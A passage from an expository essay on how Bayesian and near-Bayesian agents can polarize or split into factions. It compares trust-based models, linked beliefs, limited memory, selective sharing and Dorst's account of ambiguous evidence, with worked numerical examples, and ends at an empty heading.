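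The claim that the agents are free of bias, motivated reasoning and social pressure is strongest when they begin with random credences on every question. It is weaker when the community is already split on one question, because no evidence could change the agents' minds on that question and one camp is certain of something false. If the fixed beliefs stand for a social identity, agents discount evidence because it comes from another social group, which many people would call prejudice. That interpretation also conflicts with Weatherall and O'Connor's statement, in their conclusion, that the agents do not see one another as insiders and outsiders. Only the version in which all the beliefs form together supports the claim that factions can arise without these influences.

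### Testing only the option you favor

The agents test B only if they already favor it, because they choose whatever seems most likely to succeed now. They are not seeking out confirming information, which Gabriel and O'Connor include in their definition of confirmation bias. A believer who tests B risks finding out that she is wrong, and a skeptic who chooses A learns nothing about B. Agents choose in the same way in the models with full trust, where communities always reach consensus.

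This policy is short-sighted, however. Suppose a skeptic's credence in B is .45. He expects 4.9 successes from ten trials of B, compared with 5 from A, so he would expect to lose a tenth of a success by testing B once. If he then stayed with whichever action looked better, he could expect to gain about .19 successes in every later round, because he might learn from the test that B is better. He could therefore expect to make up the loss in the next round. A skeptic at .2, who is more confident in A, would need about eighteen rounds.

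A skeptic who fully trusts others has less need to test B because he can learn from their trials. A skeptic who ignores everyone testing B can learn about it only by trying it himself, so he has more reason to do so, yet he never does. If he cares about future successes, this is a mistake about what to do, not a biased reading of the evidence. It may also be excusable, since a doctor could reasonably refuse to give patients a treatment she thinks is worse just to learn more about it.

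### Trusting your own data

The trust rule also makes the agents certain about their own results, since an agent is always at a distance of 0 from itself.

O'Connor and Weatherall describe how this can separate two agents who have all the same data. Suppose one agent has a credence of .55 that B is better and gets three successes in ten trials, while another has a credence of .9 and gets seven. Together the results favor neither side, so with full trust both agents would keep their original credences. But their credences are .35 apart, so with m at 2 each gives the other's result a weight of only 30 percent. If they set that weight before the round and update on their own results first, the less confident agent falls to .30 and the more confident one rises to .95. They are now .65 apart, so the less confident agent will ignore the other's next report.

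Some preference for one's own data is reasonable, since Jill knows that she didn't invent her results and can't be as sure about Ian's. But the argument for the trust rule is that people with false beliefs are probably unreliable, and Jill's beliefs may be the false ones, because her credence at the start of the simulation is as random as his. If she took that possibility seriously, she would discount her own results somewhat too, or discount his less.

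## Factions among ideal Bayesians who see the same evidence

Factions can also form among people who fully meet the Bayesian standard and all see the same evidence. This doesn't require the trust rule, or even any contact between people. But the questions have to be related, so that a person's belief about one affects how they interpret evidence about another.

### Opposite conclusions from the same evidence

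The two colleagues assessing a new drug agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, but equally rational people can disagree about this, as Jern, Chang and Kemp show in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014). Suppose Smith and Jones have left a chess game unfinished. Alice and Bob see the board and agree that white is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes that Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is stronger.

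Jern and colleagues use Bayesian networks to work out when this can happen. In these diagrams, arrows run from each factor to whatever it directly influences, with a probability for each possible outcome. They assume that two people agree on everything in the network except their credences about its roots, the factors that no arrow points to. If every path from the roots to the evidence passes through the hypothesis, the two people must revise their credences in the hypothesis in the same direction. They can revise them in opposite directions only if some background factor affects the evidence by another path, as the choice of colors does in the chess game.

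Jern and colleagues apply this to the death penalty experiment by Lord and colleagues. Suppose a study has a 90 percent chance of reaching the right answer if the experts' consensus is right, but a 50 percent chance if the consensus is wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Alice's credence that the death penalty deters crime is .8, but her credence that most experts believe it does is .2. She then reads one study on each side. Conflicting results are more likely if the consensus is wrong, because studies are then no better than coin tosses. Alice thinks the consensus is probably wrong if the death penalty deters crime, so for her the two studies favor deterrence by a ratio of .218 to .122, and her credence rises to .88. Bob starts with credences of .2 and .8, and the same studies lower his credence in deterrence to .12.

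Jern and colleagues argue only that the experiment can't rule out that the participants reasoned like this, so it doesn't prove that anyone was irrational. The result also doesn't depend on carefully chosen numbers. When they filled in three such networks with random probabilities, 20,000 times for each version, two people with different priors moved further apart in 4.8 to 11.7 percent of cases.

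They also tested whether people respond to background beliefs in this way. In their example, a doctor gives credences of .40 and .25 to two diseases in one class, and .05 and .30 to two diseases in another. A test indicates the right disease 70 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. One test indicates the disease the doctor thinks most likely, and another indicates the one she thinks least likely. At least one result must be wrong, probably the second, so her credence in the first class rises from .65 to .82. A doctor with the opposite priors, seeing the same results, becomes equally confident in the other class.

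The 417 participants saw a chart of how common four such diseases were, then two conflicting test results. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent of those who should have become more certain did, compared with 22 percent of a control group whose tests should have made no difference. Without that question, the proportion was still significantly above the control group's 20 percent, but the most common response was to become less certain. Some people seem to reason as the analysis predicts, though many do not.

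### The barometer

These examples concern a single hypothesis. Freeborn extends the idea to a population of agents with several related beliefs. The agents share the same network and probabilities, and receive the same evidence, which bears directly on only one of the beliefs. They differ only in their starting credences about the roots, which are random and therefore uncorrelated.

In Freeborn's main example, people consider whether the air pressure is low and whether a barometer is good. A bad barometer here is systematically wrong. The barometer has a .9 chance of reading "low" if the pressure is low and the barometer is good, or if the pressure is high and the barometer is bad. Otherwise the chance is .1.

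Suppose Ann, Bill, Carla and Dev all learn that the barometer reads "low". The table gives their invented starting credences, which follow the same pattern as those of the population without factions in the climate and guns example but are less extreme.

| Person | Before: low pressure | Before: good instrument | After: low pressure | After: good instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | .70 | .70 | .82 | .82 |
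| Bill | .70 | .30 | .55 | .45 |
| Carla | .30 | .70 | .45 | .55 |
| Dev | .30 | .30 | .18 | .18 |

Dev starts with a credence of .7 × .7, or .49, that the pressure is high and the instrument is bad. A "low" reading is likely if both are true, so his credence in that combination rises to .78. Ann reasons the same way about low pressure and a good instrument. Both have become more confident in what they already believed, and neither has made a mistake.

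At the start, a person's view of the pressure did not predict their view of the instrument. Afterwards, the correlation between the two was .96. Bill and Carla, whose starting beliefs made a "low" reading surprising, moved toward the middle. In Freeborn's simulation, 40 people with a wide range of starting credences formed two clusters, one believing in low pressure and a good instrument and the other in high pressure and a bad one.

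More beliefs can produce more factions. Freeborn adds two questions: whether the barometer is aneroid (a type that works without liquid) and whether aneroid barometers are reliable. People who think the instrument is good can believe that it is aneroid and that aneroid barometers are reliable, or that it is not aneroid and that aneroid barometers are systematically wrong. People who think it is bad can hold either of the other two combinations. A simulated population of 60 split into four clusters on these questions.

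The reading can push people's beliefs about the pressure in opposite directions only if some of them think the barometer probably tends to give the wrong reading. If a bad barometer merely gave random readings, a "low" reading could never be evidence of high pressure. Dev's credence in low pressure would then rise from .30 to .41, although his credence in the instrument would still fall, to .23. The same condition applied to John in Olsson's example. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, likewise finds that Bayesians can polarize when they are uncertain and disagree about how biased a public source is.

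To illustrate how factions could form in society, Freeborn uses trust in scientists, which could connect people's beliefs about vaccines with their beliefs about climate change. By this reasoning, hearing scientists endorse a vaccine could make someone more skeptical of it if they think scientists tend to endorse dangerous vaccines, but should not if they think scientists are merely uninformed.

### Must polarization take the form of factions?

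Freeborn also argues that ideal Bayesians who share evidence should never expect their beliefs to spread out in all directions. If their beliefs grow further apart overall, they should expect factions.

The argument depends on the difference between marginal and joint beliefs. Marginal beliefs are credences about each question taken singly, such as Ann's .82 in low pressure. Joint beliefs are credences about combinations, such as low pressure *and* a good instrument. Freeborn compares people on both, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q whose average is M, it is

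JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum of P × log(P/M) over all possibilities. The JS divergence is 0 when two people agree completely and increases as their beliefs become easier to tell apart. A population *converges* if the average JS divergence between its members' marginal beliefs falls. It *factionalizes* if that average rises while the average for joint beliefs falls. If the marginal average rises and the joint average does not fall, Freeborn calls this *general divergence*.

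The four people in the table factionalize by this definition. If we use natural logarithms and count only their beliefs about the pressure and the instrument, both averages start at .105. After the reading, the average for marginal beliefs rises to .135 and the average for joint beliefs falls to .096. They disagree more about each question, but they now agree that the two answers probably match.

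The average divergence across all pairs falls, but the divergence between Ann's and Dev's joint beliefs rises from .15 to .24. The average falls mainly because Bill's and Carla's joint beliefs become much more alike. Two opposed factions can therefore move further apart even by the measure meant to show their convergence.

The argument that nobody should *expect* general divergence uses the chain rule for KL divergence. The KL divergence between two people's beliefs equals the divergence between their predictions about the evidence plus the divergence that the first person expects to remain after they learn it. Neither term can be negative, so the expected remaining divergence cannot be greater than the present divergence. Freeborn points out that the actual divergence can still increase after a surprising result.

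Ann and Dev's example shows how expected and actual divergence can differ. Both thought there was a 56 percent chance that the barometer would read "low". That reading raised the JS divergence between their joint beliefs to .24, but a "high" reading would have reduced it to .03. The probability-weighted average is .15, exactly the starting value. Freeborn's proof that the expected divergence must fall holds only if two people make different predictions about the evidence.

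Another problem is that the proof concerns the KL divergence, while factions are defined using the JS divergence. A result for the first doesn't always hold for the second, although Freeborn says that it follows immediately. For example, suppose a barometer is either always right or always wrong. One person has credence .9 that the pressure is low and .9 that the barometer is good, while another has credences of .1 and .5. The first person should expect the JS divergence between their joint beliefs to rise slightly after seeing its reading, from .41 to .42. So the claim that polarization must take the form of factions is too strong, although the network strongly favors them in the barometer example.

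Factions also seem to arise generically, without specific initial conditions, according to Freeborn's dissertation, *Polarization and Factionalization for Agents with Multiple, Related Beliefs*. However, Dorst notes in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian assumptions make it irrational for people to polarize in a direction they can predict.

### Learning that two issues go together

The people in the barometer example agree from the start on how their questions are related, but *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2026) models people who polarize because they learn that two questions are related.

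Lena and Hal want to find the best policy on the economy and on immigration. On each issue, the best policy is either low (liberal) or high (conservative). Lena leans toward low on both issues and Hal toward high. They then learn that the best policies are either both low or both high, but they learn nothing about which.

| Best policies | Lena before | Lena after | Hal before | Hal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
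| Both low | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Economy low, immigration high | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Economy high, immigration low | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Both high | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| **Total credence in "low" on each issue** | **5/8** | **3/4** | **3/8** | **1/4** |

The evidence rules out the two mixed possibilities, which had kept both people's views moderate, and each person scales up the probabilities of the two that remain. Lena considers "both low" three times as likely as "both high", so her probability of "low" on each issue rises from 5/8 to 3/4. Hal moves equally far toward "high".

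Before the evidence arrived, each person thought the answers equally likely to match or differ. If they had learned instead that the answers differ, both would have ended at 1/2 on each issue and agreed completely. Danenberg gives similar examples in which divergence is much more likely but also smaller. If both people are 90 percent sure in advance that the answers match, learning that they do widens the gap between them by only .05 on each issue, compared with .25 when they are 50 percent sure.

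Danenberg suggests that people might learn such a connection as they come to understand an ideology according to which some combinations of positions are inconsistent. Evidence that two scientific hypotheses have a common cause could work the same way. Either could make an existing division worse, but Lena already leaned toward low on both issues and Hal toward high on both, and the model doesn't explain how they came to hold those bundles of beliefs.

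### When the division is permanent

More evidence of the same kind will not bring Lena and Hal to agree on either issue. Danenberg considers an unlimited series of signals, each as likely if both answers are low as if both are high. Two people who see such signals can become convinced that the answers match, but can never learn whether both are low or both are high. Lena and Hal would eventually agree about every signal still to come, as the merging theorem implies, but their probabilities on each issue would still differ by 1/2.

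For two issues that may each have several possible answers, Danenberg works out exactly what kind of evidence can cause a lasting division on both. In the long run, evidence divides the possible pairs of answers into those it rules out and those it leaves open. Apart from some borderline cases, three conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- **Spanning:** the pairs left open include the lowest and the highest answer on each issue, and so do the pairs ruled out.
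- **Balance:** the evidence does not point decisively toward low answers on both issues, or toward high answers on both.
- **Non-compensation:** the evidence does not show that one issue's answer is above some threshold exactly when the other's is below one.

With two possible answers per issue, only evidence that the answers match meets all three conditions. Evidence that they differ meets only the first two. Once two people learn that exactly one answer is high, each person's credences in "high" on the two issues must add up to 1. Lena's credences can fall on both issues only if they added up to more than 1 before, and Hal's can rise on both only if his added up to less than 1. But then Lena would have started out more conservative than Hal.

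When each question has more possible answers, people can become lastingly divided without learning that the answers to the two questions match. Evidence that rules out only the two extreme pairs, lowest on both questions and highest on both, can also polarize people on each question, although it makes the questions less closely aligned. This kind of polarization requires a connection between the questions, but that connection doesn't have to make people's positions more uniform.

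### What ideal Bayesians cannot do

*Polarization and Ambiguity* (Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff, 2011) gave economists reason to doubt that ideal Bayesians could form factions after seeing the same evidence. It proved that two Bayesians can't polarize on a single scale if they agree on how likely a signal is under each possible answer. Polarization here means that the lower person's whole distribution of belief shifts down and the higher person's whole distribution shifts up.

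Danenberg summarizes the proof. A person's credence in an answer rises only if the evidence was more likely under that answer than the person expected overall. The person whose beliefs start lower can shift down only if the evidence is at least as likely under the lowest answer as under the highest, and the person whose beliefs start higher can shift up only if the reverse is true. Since they agree on these likelihoods, the evidence must be equally likely under both extremes, and neither person's credence in either extreme can change. The same reasoning applies to the next answers in from each end, and so on until no credence can change. Baliga and colleagues conclude that polarization of this kind requires something else, and propose an aversion to ambiguity.

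Lena and Hal polarize in this sense on each of two issues. The proof does not cover them because they consider both issues at once, and may disagree about how likely the evidence is given the answer to only one of them. But Danenberg shows that part of the impossibility result still holds for beliefs about combinations of answers.

| What moves apart | After one piece of evidence | Permanently, with unlimited evidence of the same kind |
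|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about each issue singly | possible | possible |
| Also beliefs that several issues are all high | possible | impossible |
| Also beliefs about every other event that higher answers make true, such as "at least one issue is high" | impossible | impossible |

The second row holds because lasting evidence rules out some possibilities and scales up everyone's credence in the rest. Both people therefore move in the same direction on "both high". If the evidence leaves it open, both become more confident in it, as Lena does when her credence rises from 1/8 to 1/4. If the evidence rules it out, both credences fall to zero.

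This suggests a test of whether actual polarization could be Bayesian. If liberals became more confident that the liberal answer was right on every issue and less confident that the conservative answer was, while conservatives did the reverse, they could not all be ideal Bayesians responding to the same evidence in the way Danenberg describes. But survey questions usually cover one issue at a time, and the model allows polarization on single issues.

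### Unlimited evidence that settles every question

The barometer reading never establishes whether the pressure is low, and Lena and Hal never learn whether both answers are low or high. Nielsen and Stewart argue that even complete evidence does not guarantee that a group of ideal Bayesians will come to agree.

They begin with cases of limited evidence, and distinguish polarization about one event from polarization over beliefs as a whole. In one example, two polling experts forecast an election in which each of two parties has two possible candidates. The first expert gives one party a 5/12 chance of winning, and the second gives it 7/12. Both experts then learn who won the primaries. The first thinks the party has chosen its weaker candidate, and lowers its chance to 1/3. The second thinks it has chosen its stronger one, and raises its chance to 2/3. But the largest difference between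 their probabilities for any event, called the total variation distance, is 1/3 both before and after. They have polarized about which party will win without disagreeing more overall. In other examples, the overall distance grows even though the two people don't move in opposite directions on any event.

For unlimited evidence, Nielsen and Stewart assume that two people see the same growing body of evidence, which would eventually settle every question. They also assume that the second person never rules out a finite body of evidence that the first thinks possible. This second assumption is weaker than the condition in the merging theorem, because the second person may still rule out something that only an infinite series of observations could establish.

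Suppose Pia and Quentin watch a coin being tossed forever. Quentin is certain that it is fair. Pia's credence is .7 that it is fair and .3 that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Both give every finite series of tosses a positive probability, but only Pia gives a positive probability to a long-run frequency of 60 percent heads. If the coin is fair, she will come to agree with him. If it is biased, she will become ever more certain of that, while he will go on attributing the extra heads to luck.

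Pia should therefore give probability .7 to consensus and .3 to complete polarization, meaning that the total variation distance between her probabilities and Quentin's approaches 1. Nielsen and Stewart prove that this holds in general, and call it the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. Any person's probabilities can be split into a part that fits what the other person thinks possible and a part that the other rules out. The person should give eventual agreement a probability equal to the size of the first part, complete polarization a probability equal to the size of the second, and settling at some distance in between a probability of 0. In this example, Quentin is sure that they will agree, since he rules out the only case in which they wouldn't.

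Nielsen and Stewart argue that nobody can leave room for every possibility, so ruling out a biased coin doesn't necessarily make Quentin irrational. When there are infinitely many possibilities of the kind that arise with endless tosses or continuous quantities, a person may have to give some of them zero probability, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which. Coherence and Bayes' rule alone therefore don't guarantee agreement. This doesn't show that people in actual disputes have ruled out each other's views, and with finite evidence it would be hard to tell people who have from those who just need more time.

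### Linked beliefs and trust compared

In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, mistrust connects people's beliefs on unrelated questions. In Freeborn's model, everyone accepts the same evidence equally, and factions form because the questions are related. The people in Freeborn's model would divide in the same way even if they never met and knew nothing about each other's beliefs.

Freeborn's agents also meet the Bayesian standard. Each piece of evidence has a fixed likelihood ratio, so Weisberg's objection about the order of reports does not apply. Freeborn's model is the better evidence that factions can form among fully rational people.

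But linked beliefs don't explain the kind of bundle Weatherall and O'Connor began with. If people regard two questions as unrelated and receive separate evidence about each, evidence on one gives an ideal Bayesian no reason to change her mind about the other. Any correlation across the population would have to come from the beliefs people started with. To explain why views on climate and guns go together, a defender of linked beliefs has to find something that connects the two issues. Trust in scientists might connect climate and vaccines, but that is close to a common cause explanation, which Weatherall and O'Connor wanted to show was unnecessary.

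The two models also differ in which beliefs should go together. In the barometer example, belief in low pressure always goes with belief in a good instrument, because the network and the reading make that combination likely. Under the trust rule, chance largely determines which answers end up in the same faction. Finding the same combination of beliefs in societies that had little contact with each other would therefore favor linked beliefs, while trust would be the more likely explanation if the combinations varied from place to place.

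The two kinds of disagreement also call for different remedies. Ann and Dev could settle theirs by checking the pressure with a second instrument that both accept, but more evidence about what the first instrument reads would divide them further. People who follow the trust rule may already have access to evidence that would settle the question, but they need a reason to believe those who report it.

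The distinction is less sharp when the instrument is a person. If Ann and Dev were judging a scientist instead of a barometer, the network would include their beliefs about the scientist's reliability. Dev would then lose trust in the scientist partly because she said something he thought unlikely, just as Jill lost trust in Ian.

Both processes could operate in the same population. Freeborn notes that people tend to trust each other less when their beliefs are very different, so factions that formed through linked beliefs might stop learning from one another. They would then be less likely to accept further evidence that could bring them back together.

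## Other ways unbiased agents can divide, and the problem of predictable divergence

Besides trust and linked beliefs, people who want the truth can also be divided because they forget part of what they have heard, pass on only part of it, or disagree about how much it proves. Most models of these processes cover a single question, so they explain polarization better than they explain factions.

### Limited memory

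In *Rational social and political polarization* (2018), Singer, Bramson and colleagues modeled deliberation, using a jury as their example. Their agents exchange reasons for and against one claim, such as that the defendant is guilty. Each reason has a fixed strength, and an agent's belief is the total strength of her reasons for the claim minus the total strength of her reasons against it. At each step, a randomly chosen agent tells everyone one of her reasons, and they all accept it at full strength.

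In a model by Singer and colleagues, no agent mistrusts another, but each can hold only seven of the 500 reasons in the world, so a new reason replaces an old one. They compared several ways of forgetting in groups of 50 agents. In some runs, the agents also received reasons directly from the world.

| What agents forget | Agents only talk to each other | Agents also receive new reasons |
|---|---|---|
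| Nothing (unlimited memory) | agreement after about 61,000 steps | agreement after about 370 steps |
| A random reason | agreement after about 3,600 steps | no lasting agreement, but no camps |
| The weakest reason | agreement after about 800 steps | agreement after about 140 steps |
| The weakest reason against the view that all their reasons together support | two camps in most runs | two camps in every run |

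With the last rule, only 45 of 1,000 groups that talked without receiving new information reached agreement. New information made the division worse, presumably because it gave each camp more strong reasons to collect for its own side. Even when agents could remember as many as half of 100 reasons, 68 percent of the groups that only talked still polarized.

Singer and colleagues argue that this way of forgetting is rational. Suppose an agent whose memory holds four reasons has two for a claim, of strengths 6 and 7, and two against it, of strengths 6 and 8. She then hears a new reason for the claim, of strength 5, so her five reasons together favor it by 4. If she drops the weakest reason, she loses the new one and rejects the claim again, although she has just seen that her full evidence supports it. If she drops the weakest opposing reason instead, she keeps the right conclusion but believes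 it with strength 10, far more than the 4 that all five reasons justified.

Singer and colleagues also discuss a more awkward case. An agent who can hold only seven reasons favors a claim by 14 to 13, then hears another reason for it, of strength 0.5. To make room, she drops an opposing reason of strength 6, and the claim's lead jumps from 1 to 7.5. They accept that a softer rule for forgetting might be better. When reasons on an agent's own side only counted double in deciding what to forget, 49 percent of groups still polarized by talking, and 84 percent did with outside information.

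Another objection applies even under the softer rules, because the agents still take the reasons they remember at face value. A person who knew how her memory worked would know that it had been removing opposing reasons, and could allow for the missing ones.

The model polarizes agents on one claim. Adding a second, unrelated claim with its own reasons would not produce factions, because what an agent forgot about one claim would not affect its view of the other.

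### Sharing only the best evidence

In *Rational Polarization: Sharing Only One's Best Evidence Can Lead to Group Polarization* (2024), Assaad and Hahn used a model without mistrust or forgetting. Its 50 agents start with a credence of .5 in a hypothesis and agree on what each piece of evidence shows. They apply Bayes' rule to everything they hear and never count the same evidence twice. Ten agents start with one piece of evidence each, and agents can talk only to their neighbors in a network.

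When agents passed on evidence at random, or mostly passed on what they had heard most recently, every piece eventually reached everyone. As long as the network connected all the agents, they ended up with the same credence as each other in every run. Groups divided only when agents shared just the piece of evidence that best supported their current view.

Suppose an agent has one piece of evidence that would by itself raise her credence from .5 to .9, and another that would by itself lower it from .5 to .2. With both, her credence is .69. She shares the first but never the second, so a neighbor with no other evidence moves to .9 and becomes more confident than she is. After sharing her best piece, she has nothing more to tell that neighbor unless she changes sides or hears something stronger.

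Disagreement was greatest when each agent had two neighbors and the evidence was evenly balanced, with credences covering about .9 of the scale. It almost vanished when each agent had 48 neighbors and the evidence was nearly conclusive. Even in divided groups, the agents usually settled at scattered credences instead of forming two camps. Assaad and Hahn count any such spread as polarization, which is a looser use of the word than the one adopted here. There are also no factions, because the agents consider only one hypothesis.

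Bayes' rule doesn't determine what people should tell each other, and Assaad and Hahn point out that nobody can share everything they know about a complicated subject. The model is again weaker in how its agents treat selected evidence. A listener who knew that her neighbor shared only favorable evidence would suspect that unfavorable evidence existed too, but the model's listeners never consider why they received one piece and not another.

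*Multi-Option Polarization* (Assaad 2025) extended the model to questions with several possible answers, exactly one of which is right. Each piece of evidence favors one answer over each of the others by a likelihood ratio of 2. One piece gives an agent a credence of .67 in that answer if there are two possible answers, but only .22 if there are eight. As the number of answers grew, agents favored a wider range of them but disagreed less strongly about each. Extra answers therefore increase polarization as measured by the number of camps, but reduce it as measured by the distance between them. Assaad distinguishes this case from disagreement over several questions, and a population split among eight answers to one question still has no factions in the sense used here.

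### Disagreement about what a result proves

All the agents so far agree on how strongly a given result supports a hypothesis, but scientists with different background theories often don't. Suppose a hypothesis is true and half of all observations are positive, whereas 60 percent would be if it were false. Two scientists see all the data and know the 60 percent figure. One correctly thinks the hypothesis predicts 50 percent positive observations, but the other thinks it predicts 35 percent. Both start with a credence of .5 in the hypothesis.

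| Data | Scientist who expects 50% | Scientist who expects 35% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 positives in 10 | .55 | .43 | .12 |
| 50 positives in 100 | .89 | .06 | .82 |

In simulations of communities like this, scientists also discuss their background theories, but only with people whose theories and credences are both close enough to their own. They adopt the average figure among those they listen to, then reassess all the data. If these two talk after ten observations, they settle on 42.5 percent and both slightly favor the hypothesis. After a hundred observations, their credences may be too far apart for them to talk.

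Larger experiments could therefore make correct agreement less likely. This happened mainly when scientists would discuss theories with people whose figures differed moderately from theirs, but not with people whose figures were very different. Across all settings, 78 percent of runs ended in agreement on the truth, and most of the rest polarized.

The scientists in these communities accept each other's data, but they apply something like the trust rule to each other's assumptions. An ideal Bayesian would also have credences about what the hypothesis predicts, whereas these scientists each settle on one figure and average it with their friends'. Members of a camp may share an assumption as well as a conclusion, but the two beliefs are related, because the assumption leads to the conclusion.

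### Coherence and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes an *epistemic bubble*, whose members don't hear from outsiders, from an *echo chamber*, whose members distrust them. More information can break up a bubble but not an echo chamber. Justin and Trpin (2025) asked in *Coherentist Echo Chambers* whether a bubble could become an echo chamber without anyone setting out to discredit outsiders.

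Their ten agents try to learn how likely clouds, rain, a running sprinkler and wet grass are to occur together. In each round, every agent makes 100 observations and shares them. The agents start with false beliefs, and at first all their observations come from a source that supports those beliefs. The chance of receiving misleading observations then falls by one percentage point per round, so after 100 rounds all new observations are accurate.

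Some agents accept all the information they receive. The others, the coherentists, first work out which state of affairs would seem most likely if they accepted the new information. They accept it only if this state is at least as coherent as the one they currently think most likely. Justin and Trpin used three measures of coherence. One divides the probability that several claims are all true by the product of their separate probabilities. Two claims that each have a probability of .5 score 1 if they are independent, and 1.6 if the probability that both are true is .4.

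The agents who accepted everything came to hold accurate beliefs, but the coherentists on average did not, and their beliefs barely changed in the 200 rounds after the misleading source disappeared. Justin and Trpin made that source more coherent than the truth, arguing that conspiracy theories often are, and did not test a misleading source that was less coherent than the truth. They describe coherence-based reasoning as potentially rational, but an ideal Bayesian would not discard an observation because it made their picture of the world less coherent. Rejecting evidence for its content is also close to confirmation bias as Gabriel and O'Connor define it.

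This model comes closest to producing factions, since the two groups end up disagreeing about several things. But those things are connected, and the coherentists have only kept beliefs that everyone held at the start, so the model better explains how a faction might survive than how one might form.

### Foreseeing your own change of mind

In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen had to choose between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. He was undecided about whether philosophers were right to distinguish analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, from synthetic ones. He knew that most students at Oxford accepted the distinction and most at Harvard did not. Dorst uses this example to show that people can foresee how their surroundings will change their minds. Once Cohen had chosen Oxford, he could expect to come to accept the distinction, even though his choice was no evidence for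 it.

A standard Bayesian could not expect this. In an example from Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, you have a credence of .5 that a coin is fair and .5 that it lands heads 70 percent of the time. If you see it land heads, your credence that it is fair will fall to .417, and if you see tails it will rise to .625. You think heads has a 60 percent chance, so the average of your possible new credences is .6 × .417 + .4 × .625, or .5, which is where you started. This holds for any hypothesis H and evidence E, because

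P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not-E) × P(not-E) = P(H)

You can expect to change your mind, but not in a particular direction on average. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and philosophers call it Reflection. Ann and Dev could not have foreseen that the barometer reading would move them apart, because a "high" reading would have brought them closer together.

It is hard to show that people's political opinions violate this rule. In figures Dorst cites, 30.3 percent of students become more liberal at college and 16.8 percent become more conservative, but the average change also depends on how far each student moves. Dorst therefore offers another argument, which applies directly to factions.

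Nathan is about to start following politics. His credence is .5 that abortion is wrong and .5 that guns increase safety, and he regards the two claims as unrelated. His credence that they are both true or both false is therefore .5. But he knows that most people who follow politics end up accepting both or rejecting both. Suppose he gives himself a 40 percent chance of becoming at least 70 percent confident that both are true, and a 40 percent chance of becoming at least 70 percent confident that both are false. Then he expects his future credence that they are both true or both false to average at least .8 × .7, or .56. He can expect to become more confident that the claims are both true or both false, even though he doesn't know which side he will join.

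The general version of this argument uses covariance, which here is the credence that both claims are true minus the product of the credences in each. It is zero if Nathan thinks the claims are unrelated, and positive if he thinks they tend to be true together. For a standard Bayesian,

covariance now = expected covariance later + covariance between the two later credences

Nathan expects his two later credences to rise or fall together, so the last term is positive and he must expect his covariance to fall. Dorst thinks this expectation would be bizarre. It would be if Nathan's covariance started at zero, because he would have to expect to learn that the claims count against each other. But suppose he already suspects that one party is right about most things, and has a credence of .35 that both claims are true, .35 that both are false, and .15 in each possibility where only one is true.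 His covariance is then .1. Learning both answers for certain would reduce it to zero, because he would have nothing left to infer. So the argument is strong only against people who regard the questions as unrelated, as Weatherall and O'Connor's agents do.

### Ambiguous evidence

Dorst thinks that foreseeable changes of mind can be rational if the evidence is *ambiguous*, meaning that a rational person can be unsure what credence it supports. In the main example, a word search, Haley has seven seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make a word. She knows that someone tossed a fair coin and gave her a string that can be completed if the coin landed heads, or one that can't if it landed tails.

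If Haley finds a word ("planet"), she can be certain the coin landed heads. If she doesn't, there may be no word, or she may have missed an obvious one. The table compares a standard Bayesian response with Dorst's, assuming that when there is a word, she finds it half the time.

| What happens | Chance | Standard credence in heads | Dorst's rational credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
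| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1/2** | **7/12, or about .58** |

The difference comes from the second row. Dorst supposes that a string with a solution looks subtly more like a word, and that Haley should respond to this even though she can't be sure she has noticed it. She can then expect her credence in heads to rise on average, yet in every row it is at least as accurate as the standard Bayesian's.

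Dorst counts an update as rational if you would beforehand be willing to let your later self make any decision for you. Dorst proves that if rational people are always certain what their evidence supports, an update meets this standard exactly when they cannot foresee which way their opinion will move. If they can be unsure what their evidence supports, an update may meet the standard even though its direction is foreseeable.

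An expected rise from .50 to .58 is small, but Dorst's main theorem concerns a long series of searches, each with its own coin. Haley starts about 50 percent confident that most of the coins landed heads. She can expect each step to make her more accurate about the coins, yet be almost certain from the start that she will become almost certain that most landed heads. Thomas, whose strings have solutions when the coins land *tails*, can foresee becoming just as sure that most landed tails.

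The theorem requires a weaker standard of rationality than being willing to let one's later self make any decision. Someone who met that stronger standard couldn't be 90 percent sure of becoming 90 percent confident in a claim unless she was already at least 81 percent confident in it. Dorst therefore requires only that each step improve Haley's accuracy on the question she cares about, and lets her forget the letters after each search while keeping the opinion she formed. Dorst acknowledges that some readers will think this gives up too much.

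### The experiment

Dorst tested the idea on people who each judged four coin tosses. Half of those doing word searches were in Haley's position and half in Thomas's. By the end, average confidence in heads was 57.7 percent in the first group and 36.3 percent in the second, though everyone knew the coins were fair.

Failing to find a word is weak evidence as well as ambiguous evidence, and people may react too little to weak evidence. To test this, other participants saw a marble drawn from one of two urns, the first holding a black and a red marble and the second holding two red ones. A black marble must have come from the first urn, while a red one is weak evidence for the second, but it is clear how weak. These participants diverged significantly less than those who searched for words.

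The experiment shows that an experimenter can predict the drift but, as Dorst says, it doesn't establish that the participants could predict it. It also can't show that they were rational, because people who overestimate how many words they miss would drift in the same way.

Dorst suggests that looking for flaws in a study is like looking for words. A flaw is clear evidence against the study, but when you find none, "you don't know what to make of it," as Dorst told MIT News. People tend to be better at finding flaws in studies they disagree with. In Dorst's simulations, agents chose which study to examine by how much they expected to learn, so they more often examined the studies in which they were better at finding flaws. Two groups with different skills drifted apart as a result.

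### The main objection

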